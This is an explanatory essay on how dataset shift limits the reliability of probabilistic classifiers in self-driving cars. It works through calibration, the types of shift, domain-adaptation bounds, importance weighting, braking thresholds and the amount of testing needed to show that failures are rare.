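# Dataset Shift and the Reliability Limits of Probabilistic Classifiers in Self-Driving Cars

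## Classifiers in self-driving cars and what dataset shift means

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. It uses data from cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is on the road, then controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Neural networks do most of this work, and many of them are probabilistic classifiers. An ordinary classifier returns only one label, but a probabilistic classifier returns a probability for every possible label, such as 0.90 for "pedestrian" and 0.06 for "cyclist".

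Developers fit these networks to large collections of recorded driving. The fit is statistical, so it carries over to new driving only as far as that driving resembles the recordings. Dataset shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the joint distribution in use. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) introduced the term in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. They gave the example of a spam filter that took years to build and then received new kinds of spam. They also observed that textbook methods assume the two distributions are identical. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the same idea in the literature under half a dozen other names and recommended "dataset shift" as the standard term.

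### From the sensor to the brake

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road at night. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour in the same situation would cover about 18 metres per second.

In the classical modular design, the camera delivers a fresh grid of pixels many times a second and the lidar a cloud of points. A detector, which is a neural network, proposes boxes around regions that may contain an object, usually many overlapping ones, and a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score. For each box the network's last layer produces a raw score z for every class on a fixed list of K classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

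p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) gives a version that first divides each score by a constant called the temperature, which stays at 1 during training.

Suppose a box contains a person and a bicycle, and its scores are 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.6 for bicycle, 0.2 for vehicle and 1.0 for background. The formula converts these scores to probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.17. If the software discards every box in which no single class reaches 0.50, it discards this one, even though the probability that something is there is 83%, because most of that probability is split between pedestrian and bicycle.

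During training, developers adjust the network until it assigns the correct label a high probability on average. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at Bosch, point out that this penalty does not account for how dangerous a mistake is, although mistaking a person for road surface is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. They also warn against reading a softmax value as the probability that the label is right. The values sum to one over a fixed list of labels, so the network divides all the probability among those labels even when the object is not on the list. Developers have to measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, because the softmax formula does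 not guarantee it.

A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a position, speed and heading. It depends on steady detections, which it does not always get. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that a network detects only sporadically, or with widely varying confidence, over a short stretch of video in which the scene barely changes.

Two further stages, forecasting and planning, use the track. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo technical report, describes forecasting as predicting the likely future paths of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and planning as producing a path for the car that is safe and comfortable given those predictions. Forecasts depend on the object's label, because a pedestrian may well continue across the lane while a cyclist usually rides along it. They also carry probabilities, for instance 0.7 that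 the person keeps walking and 0.3 that they stop. Finally, a controller turns the chosen path into steering and brake commands. A hard stop from 40 miles per hour, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 23 metres, and a one-second delay anywhere earlier in the chain adds another 18.

### Where the probabilities sit in newer models

Developers have been replacing that chain of modules with end-to-end models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines an end-to-end model as a single neural network that maps sensor observations to actions or planned trajectories. Engineers train the whole network together, often to imitate recorded driving, instead of designing the interfaces between detector, forecaster and planner by hand. The developers' papers show that these models still use probabilities, but in several other places.

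NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) joins a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to a smaller network that produces the path. The path covers about six seconds and has 64 points, each with an acceleration and a curvature. For training, NVIDIA divides the range of each value into bins and gives every bin its own token, so a path becomes 128 tokens, two per point. The model learns to put high probability on the correct token, with the same cross-entropy penalty used to train a detector. It is in effect a classifier whose classes are ranges of acceleration and curvature instead of objects such as pedestrians and cones.

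On the road, the car uses a faster method called flow matching, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) briefly describes for the Alpamayo family. The smaller network starts with random numbers and, in ten steps, turns them into a plausible sequence of accelerations and curvatures, conditioned on the camera images, the car's recent motion and a written chain of reasoning. Different random numbers can lead to different paths, so the uncertainty lies in the spread of the paths, and the network doesn't output a single probability such as "0.45 pedestrian". When NVIDIA measured accuracy against recorded driving, it drew six paths and counted only the one closest to what the recorded vehicle did. This is lenient because a car has to commit to one path.

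*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, keeps more of the older components. It has a detection head that scores objects by class. It also computes a probability distribution over distance bins for each pixel and generates text from next-token probabilities. Its plan, 50 points over five seconds, is a sample from a distribution over trajectories given the sensor data, the past motion and the navigation instruction. The planner uses internal features of the shared vision-language model, not the detected boxes, and the developers describe the detection head as a probe of what those features contain. An engineer can learn something about the features from a weak "pedestrian" score in that head, but the score does not determine whether the car brakes.

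Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights became available in August 2026, also outputs a label alongside the path. This "meta-action" is a named decision such as yield, change lanes or stop. NVIDIA intends this large model mainly for the cloud, where developers can distil it into smaller models that run in the vehicle.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a design between the two extremes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes, along with richer internal features, while a vision-language model handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third component predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's trajectories, which a separate onboard layer checks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens the vision-language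 part to Tesla's and Wayve's descriptions of their own systems. Waymo's account does not explain how the components express uncertainty, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much a single class probability still influences the car's decisions.

All of these designs are vulnerable to dataset shift. An end-to-end model learns from a finite set of recordings, and its "label" is the path that a good driver would take. The 2025 survey describes imitation-trained models as still sensitive to distribution shift, and *Alpamayo-R1* states that such models remain brittle in rare, safety-critical situations.

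End-to-end driving also has its own source of shift. Most training is open-loop: the model's output is compared with a recording but doesn't change it. On the road the loop is closed, because every steering decision alters the next camera image. If a small error takes the car half a metre to the left, its cameras record the street from a position that the human drivers in the training data rarely occupied, which makes another error more likely. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* gives these compounding errors as a reason to train in simulation, where the model's actions affect what happens next.

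### Training, test and deployment distributions

Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for its correct label. A distribution p(x,y) states how often each pairing of input and label turns up. Three such distributions matter for a self-driving car. The training distribution is the source of the examples to which developers fit the network. The test distribution is the source of the examples that they hold back to measure its accuracy. The deployment distribution is what the car meets on the road. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "test" for deployment, which is a common trap in this literature.)

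A test score estimates performance only under the test distribution. Training and test examples usually come from the same collection effort, so careful developers work to keep them apart. Otherwise, near-identical frames from one video can end up in both sets and inflate the score, which Abrecht and colleagues call leakage. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities and 25 countries, and tested only in regions it had kept out of training. This checks whether the model copes with unfamiliar streets, but not whether it will cope with conditions next winter or with a different camera.

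Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace most shift to two causes. One is sample selection bias, where the way data is collected favours some cases over others. A fleet that records mainly by day in dry cities will under-represent wet nights however many hours it drives. The other is an environment that changes after collection or differs from place to place. Abrecht and colleagues list seasons, new kinds of vehicle, changing clothing fashions and ageing sensors among such changes.

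### Covariate, label and concept shift

The rules of probability allow the joint distribution to be split in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

p(x) is the frequency of each input, p(y) is the frequency of each class, p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, and p(x|y) is the range of appearances a class can have. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

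In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Fog is the usual driving example. Grey, low-contrast images become common, but the right label for a blurred pedestrian is still "pedestrian". In the opening chapter of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey explains that covariate shift is not a problem if the model of p(y|x) is correct. But a neural network only approximates p(y|x). It does so well where training examples were plentiful, but may not where they were scarce.

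Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label. In object detection the label causes the input, since the pedestrian produces the pixels, so under their definitions fog changes p(x|y) and counts as concept shift. Several of the definitions they collected drop the causal condition and depend only on whether p(y|x) has changed. This looser usage seems better for driving, because it distinguishes changes in how a scene looks from changes in the correct label.

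In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. For example, scooter riders may become more common after a city licenses a rental company, while each rider looks the same as before. If a scooter rider is four times as likely as a pedestrian to produce a certain dim silhouette, and riders made up 2% of the two groups in training, Bayes' rule gives the probability of "scooter rider" as (4 × 0.02) / (4 × 0.02 + 0.98), or about 8%. If riders make up 20% on the street, the correct probability is (4 × 0.20) / (4 × 0.20 + 0.80), or 50%. A network that learned the old proportions will still output 8%, and the forecaster will predict walking pace for something that may be moving at 15 miles per hour.

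Label shift applies only to classes the classifier was trained on. When electric scooters first appeared, many detection datasets had no category for them, and Abrecht and colleagues expect that a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and adjusting class frequencies will not correct the classifier's answer.

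In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different label. For example, a classifier might receive only a cropped image of a traffic light and return "go" or "stop". If the light is green but a police officer in the junction is holding up a hand, the right answer is "stop", even though the crop is identical to thousands of training images labelled "go". If the input included the whole scene, this would instead be a rare input with a stable label, which the classifier could in principle learn from more data. Some apparent concept shift in driving therefore occurs because the designers left relevant information out of the input.

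Real shifts mix the three types. In a freeway work zone, cones and temporary signs change the images (covariate shift), people on foot become far more common than usual (label shift), and a painted line that used to mark the edge of the lane no longer does (concept shift). Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change because they considered them rarer and "impossible to solve". Such cases are still hard to correct, since most correction methods assume that one factor stays the same. But they are probably not rare on roads, where weather, traffic and rules tend to change together.

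### Operational design domain and levels of automation

Developers can limit dataset shift by limiting the conditions in which the car drives. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to operate, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. For example, a company might confine its cars to mapped city streets, speeds below 45 miles per hour and weather without snow.

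An operational design domain narrows the deployment distribution but does not fully specify it. Abrecht and colleagues stress that the domain can only be a coarse description in human terms, whereas the network works on pixels, whose combinations are practically endless. "City street, night, dry" covers both the person with the bicycle and a person in a reflective costume carrying a ladder. A car can therefore be inside its operational design domain but well outside its training data.

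The same standard sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 by who is responsible for what. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the software may steer, control the speed or do both, but a human must watch the road throughout and correct the software's mistakes. At Level 3, the software drives by itself under certain conditions, and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human fallback within its operational design domain, which makes driverless operation possible. Level 5 would remove the limits on the domain.

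The consequences of a classifier's error depend on the level of automation. If a driver-assistance system misses the person with the bicycle, a crash follows only if the human driver also fails to brake in time, so the system's crash record measures the combined performance of system and driver. A driverless car has no human driver on board to catch the error. Its software must also recognise when conditions have left the operational design domain, for example when rain has become too heavy, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. If a neural network makes that judgement from sensor data, the judgement is also a classification and is vulnerable to the same shifts as the others.

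## Why a high average accuracy can hide a dangerous failure rate

A classifier's accuracy is an average over the encounters in its test set. An encounter is any occasion when the car has to recognise something that affects its path. An engineer who knows only that a detector gets 99.9989% of encounters right does not know where the failures occur, how much harm each one does, or whether the figure will hold in another city.

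### Rare conditions can dominate the average

Divide driving into two slices, subsets of conditions whose failure rates an engineer measures separately. Ordinary conditions make up 99% of encounters, and in them the detector fails once in a million. The other 1% are freeway work zones at night, where it fails once in a thousand. The average failure rate is each slice's rate multiplied by its share of encounters:

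0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. A fleet with a million encounters a day would have about 11 failures a day, 10 of them in work zones, so work zones would account for 1% of the encounters but about 91% of the failures. Even in work zones, the accuracy is 99.9%, which would be an excellent score on most image benchmarks.

If the fleet moves to a city with more roadworks, where work zones make up 5% of encounters, the same calculation gives about 51 failures a day, 4.6 times as many. The software and the failure rate within each slice are unchanged. This is covariate shift in its simplest form, and nobody could have predicted it from a test score from the old city.

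The split also determines which improvements are worth making. Halving the failure rate in work zones would cut the original fleet's total failures by 45%, while halving it in ordinary conditions would cut them by less than 5%.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that when a test set contains many easy cases, such as big objects in plain view, the difficult ones may barely affect the average. They treat risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a common one with mild consequences. An unweighted average can also overstate the danger. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, notes that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless. A detector that struggles only with distant vehicles is therefore safer than its average suggests.

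Slicing the data helps only if someone thinks of the right slice. The work-zone figure is itself an average, so it might hide a much higher failure rate for workers kneeling behind barrels. Abrecht and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every rare case, but they add that not all rare cases are hard.

### Braking on a small probability

Counting failures treats a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad. Suppose a detector gives a probability p that a person is in the car's path, and the car can either brake hard or carry on. Let C_false be the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real person, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if nobody is there. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

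(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this kind of threshold for two-class decisions in general. It can be right to act on the less probable class, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a case in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 0.8. For a car, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the threshold is 1/1001, or just under 0.001. The car should then brake even when the detector gives a 99.8% probability that the road is clear.

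The ratio of 1:1000 is only an illustration, and the true ratio changes from moment to moment. A hard stop is more dangerous with a lorry close behind, and a miss is more dangerous at higher speed. Planners can also ease off instead of braking hard. At a ratio of 1:1000, if easing off does a tenth as much harm as a needless hard stop and halves the harm of a collision, the car should start to ease off at a probability of 0.0002 and brake hard only above 0.0018. End-to-end models may have no explicit threshold, but their training still builds in some trade-off between needless stops and collisions.

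At such low thresholds, very small errors in the probability can reverse the decision. Suppose the true probability is 0.002 and the network outputs 0.0005, so the car carries on when it should brake. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, carrying on has an expected loss of 2 and braking about 1, so an error of 0.0015 has doubled the expected loss. An error that turned 0.9 into 0.6 would not have changed the decision. Routine calibration checks can easily miss these small errors. For example, a check that sorts probabilities into ten equal bins puts 0.002 and 0.0005 in the same bin, along with everything else below 0.1.

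As with the scooter riders, label shift alone can produce an error of this size. If pedestrians are rare in the training data and five times as common on the road, a predicted probability of 0.0005 should be about 0.0025, and the car keeps driving when it should brake.

Recalibrating the network may not fix probabilities this extreme. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined models, unrelated to driving, that either act on an item automatically or send it to a human reviewer. When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, one model's average cost per item was 1.01 after rescaling with a single temperature, compared with 0.83 using its original probabilities. The model made five errors in 1,000 items after rescaling and one before, so the gap is weak evidence about recalibration, but it does show how few events determine the outcome at an extreme threshold.

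A lower threshold also lets in more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran a general-purpose object detector on road images. They set its confidence threshold on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night the same threshold missed 28–36%. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for a car to brake for each one. The detector had no training on driving data, so a production system should do far better, but its engineers also have to trade misses against false alarms.

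### Ten looks at the same pedestrian

Waiting for several frames to agree can suppress false alarms. Repeated looks should also protect against misses, but how well depends on whether the errors are independent.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and has one second, at ten frames a second, to find them. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is too unlikely to ever happen in any fleet. If the errors are fully correlated, a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame misses them in all ten, so the chance is 1%. The per-frame miss rate is the same in both cases, but the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames differs by a factor of 10^18.

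Misses in consecutive frames are probably correlated, because the frames show the network the same coat in the same darkness, but not perfectly, because detections can be sporadic. A more realistic model gives some pedestrians a much higher miss rate than others. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames and everyone else in about 0.1%. The overall per-frame miss rate is still about 1%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now 0.01 × 0.9^10, about 0.35%, or one pedestrian in 290.

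The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the total number of missed frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) fed artificial detection errors to a simulated car that was following another vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the car detected the vehicle ahead about 75% of the time. The length of the undetected intervals had a much stronger effect.

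*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The errors imitated deliberate attacks, so the figure does not estimate ordinary crash risk. But at ten frames a second, 0.4 seconds is only four frames. If misses were independent, four in a row would happen once in 100 million times, whereas in the mixture above they happen about once in 150. The same reasoning applies when fog degrades a camera and a lidar together.

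### A bound on error in new conditions

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows the failure rates in the conditions the car will meet. Usually the developer has labelled data from one distribution, the source, and wants to know the error rate on another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how far the two error rates can diverge. For a classifier h that chooses between two labels, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

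ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence d(S,T) compares the inputs. Take any two classifiers of the same general type as h, and find how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair can produce. Finally, λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

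To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on the target at most ½ d(S,T) more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the target error of h*, ½ d(S,T), and the source errors of h and h* gives the bound.

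For example, suppose a detector errs on 0.1% of daytime images, and the pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between day and night disagrees on 1% of daytime images and 6% of night images. Half the divergence is then 5%. If λ is 0.5%, the detector's error rate at night is at most 0.1% + 5% + 0.5% = 5.6%. The true rate may be much lower, but the low daytime error rate does not guarantee that.

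For modern networks the bound is usually too loose to guarantee anything. Ben-David and colleagues show that an engineer can estimate a closely related divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A neural network can easily tell night from day, which pushes the divergence towards its maximum of 2, and the bound then allows an error rate of 100%. The omitted sampling term loosens the bound further. For a class of classifiers flexible enough to label some set of 1,000 points in every possible way, that term alone is about 0.68 with a million unlabelled images from each distribution and 95% confidence, and large networks are far more flexible. A loose bound is not evidence that a detector will fail at night, but it cannot support a claim of one failure in a million.

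Concept shift enters through the term λ. Suppose 2% of the inputs in each distribution are of a kind whose correct label is reversed in the target. Every classifier must get those inputs wrong in either the source or the target, so λ is at least 2%, even if the images look identical in both. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) points out.

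### What unlabelled footage leaves open

Developers usually lack labels from the target domain. A fleet in a new city records vast amounts of video, but the video is unlabeled. Developers can use it to measure how the inputs have changed, but not how the labels have changed.

A crude classifier might label every tall, narrow shape as a pedestrian. Suppose its training data contains 1,000 roadside objects, of which 100 are pedestrians, 90 of them tall and narrow. Of the 900 other objects, such as posts and signs, 90 are also tall and narrow. In unlabelled footage from a new district, tall, narrow shapes have risen from 180 per 1,000 objects to 500. Pedestrians might be more common, with each kind of object looking as it did before (label shift), or tall, narrow objects of every kind might be more common, with an object of a given shape as likely as before to be a pedestrian (covariate shift).

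| Per 1,000 objects | Tall, narrow shapes | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 180 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| New district under label shift | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| New district under covariate shift | 500 | 6 | 250 | 26% |

The footage is the same under label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, the classifier has the same error rate as before, but it misses eight times as many pedestrians as it would under covariate shift. When a miss is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm, label shift is much more dangerous, even though the classifier is more accurate under it.

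In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even a developer who knew the source distribution and the target inputs perfectly could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without an assumption that fixes the probability of each label given the input. Concept shift changes that probability, and it can do so without changing the footage.

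Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source data. The share of unlabelled target examples above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the target data. On various image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times more precise than those of earlier methods. So unlabelled data can help estimate accuracy when shifts resemble those in the benchmarks. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts, and unlabelled footage alone is not enough to tell whether a new city presents one of them.

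*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even without concept shift, learning can fail under covariate shift unless the inputs are also similar and a single classifier does well on both distributions. Training a network until its internal features look alike on both distributions is not enough either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but adaptation still fails. By analogy, a driving network might give pedestrians at night the features of posts by day, and posts at night the features of pedestrians by day. The two sets of features could match perfectly while every label at night was wrong. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) identifies settings in which unlabelled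 target data provably help, but the number of samples required grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

### Importance weighting and its blind spot

If a developer knows how conditions have changed, importance weighting can correct the average. Each example gets the weight

w(x,y) = p_use(x,y) / p_train(x,y)

which is how much more common that example is on the road than in the data. In the work-zone example, ordinary encounters get a weight of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, and work-zone encounters get 0.05/0.01, or 5. The weighted failure rate in the old data then comes to 5.1 in 100,000, the correct figure for the new city. Under covariate shift the weights depend only on the inputs, so a developer can estimate them without labels.

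Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that importance weighting gives the exact expected loss if the training distribution covers everything the model will meet. If it does not, the weighted loss is always too low, because conditions with no training examples are left out of the sum. For example, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that no set of weights can make a dataset of men represent women.

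Suppose the new city also has trams, which the training data lacks. Trams make up 2% of encounters, and the detector fails on one in ten of them. Importance weighting would give an estimated failure rate of about 5 in 100,000, but the true rate would be about 205 in 100,000, or 41 times the estimate.

A few examples are not much better than none. If the data contains three tram encounters in a million, each gets a weight of nearly 6,700. The estimated failure rate on trams is 0% if the detector handled all three and 33% if it failed on one. In a synthetic experiment, *Mandoline* (2021) found that the weighted estimate could be worse than no correction when very few source examples overlapped with the target.

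Developers can use the same weights in training to emphasize the conditions the car will meet on the road. In deep networks, the effect tends to fade as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments with weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1, most of which made no visible difference after enough training. A plausible reason is that a large network can eventually fit every training example, and adding weight to an example it already gets right changes little. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists some training techniques that partly restore the effect, though how much depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

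Fang and colleagues propose detecting which deployment examples lie outside the training data and adding them to training directly. This requires at least a few labelled examples from the new conditions, which for the tram problem means recordings of trams.

### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also fail unevenly, such as when they are tired, drunk or driving in the dark. A car that fails badly in work zones may still kill fewer people overall than the drivers it replaces. If so, delaying it until it performs excellently in every condition would lead to deaths it could have prevented. This argument is strong, and the arithmetic partly supports it. Total harm is a weighted sum across conditions, so a large improvement in ordinary driving can outweigh a worse record in rare conditions.

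Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers fail in 20 of every million ordinary encounters and 500 of every million work-zone encounters. An automated car fails in 1 and 1,000 respectively, so it fails twice as often as humans in work zones. If work zones make up 1% of encounters, humans average about 25 failures per million and the car 11. If they make up 5%, humans average 44 and the car 51. The two averages are equal when the share is about 3.7%. The argument that the car saves lives therefore holds only for a stated mix of conditions, and only if failures in each condition do similar harm. The totals also don't show who bears the risk, which in this example shifts towards road workers. Whether a lower total should be enough for approval depends on criteria for acceptable risk as well as on statistics.

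Human drivers each make their own mistakes, whereas every car in a fleet may run the same network. If one car misclassifies a new type of road sign, all of them can make the same mistake on the same day.

Whether a real fleet is above or below the 3.7% depends on the share of hard conditions, the failure rate within them, and how strongly errors persist from frame to frame. Developers cannot derive these from theory and have to measure them on the road or in tests. Measuring a rate of one failure in a million takes a great many encounters.

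## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

The simplest way to show that failures are rare is to test the system many times and see none. Suppose a classifier fails on each case with probability p, independently of how it did on the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A classifier with a high failure rate would need a lot of luck to get through a long test. By convention, engineers tolerate a 5% chance of such luck. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

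n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

About three million labelled cases without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a classifier fails less than once in a million cases. The 95% means that a classifier with a failure rate of one in a million or higher would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the classifier's failure rate is below one in a million, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

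Good classifiers can also fail this test. One that fails once in two million cases, twice as good as the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through three million cases without a failure. Even one ten times as good as the target fails the test about a quarter of the time. A developer can allow for a failure or two by planning a longer test, since about 4.7 million cases with one failure, or 6.3 million with two, support the same claim. But the developer must set the length before testing starts, because one who keeps extending the test after each failure will pass bad classifiers more than 5% of the time.

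Each slice needs its own three million cases to show a failure rate below one in a million. In the earlier example, freeway work zones at night made up 1% of encounters, so three million encounters from ordinary traffic would include about 30,000 of them. Having no failures in those 30,000 would show only that the failure rate there is below 1 in 10,000. Collecting three million of these work-zone encounters would take 300 million encounters from ordinary traffic, so it is much cheaper to film work zones on purpose.

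### Miles needed to compare cars with human drivers

The same formula applies to whole cars, with miles in place of cases. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

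A clean record is the most favourable case, but cars that drive this far will probably be involved in some deaths. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars must drive to measure a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the relative uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x, so the estimate needs 96 deaths. At the human death rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

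Showing that cars are better than human drivers is harder still. If λ_human and λ_car are the two death rates per mile, the distance required is

n = λ_car × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_human − λ_car)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is about 124 with human drivers and 99 with the cars. The standard deviation of the cars' count is about 10, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to distinguish from chance. For cars that are 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles.

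| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if the test has no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are too low because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock note that the human death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They also note that including unreported crashes could raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles.

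Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure in a few years. But they predict deaths only if the cars have the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids most low-speed collisions but fails to detect pedestrians on unlit roads could have a lower crash rate than human drivers but a higher death rate.

Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the necessary fatality-free miles in six weeks, while 100 cars would need more than 12 years. But those 10,000 cars would already be on public roads, so the strongest evidence about deaths comes too late to inform the decision to deploy them.

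### The older argument that it cannot be done

Engineers of aircraft computers met this problem decades earlier. In 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

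Developers fix the bugs they find, but common bugs appear before rare ones. Each successive bug therefore takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the first six bugs in an experimental program. If the trend held, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in test records from a command and control system. Total testing time had to grow almost twelvefold for the estimated mean time to failure to grow 3.6-fold. Driving data probably behave similarly, since the situations a fleet has not yet met are mostly rare.

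They also asked what a clean test says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with a clean record of length t₀ will run for a further t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. By this reasoning, 275 million miles without a death give only even odds that the next 275 million will also be free of deaths.

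A good track record with earlier products is limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who again starts with no opinion would put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last ten software releases all met their safety target, that is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because a new product is never quite like the old ones.

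The argument is that testing alone cannot show beforehand that a system is very reliable, not that such systems cannot exist. American telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990.

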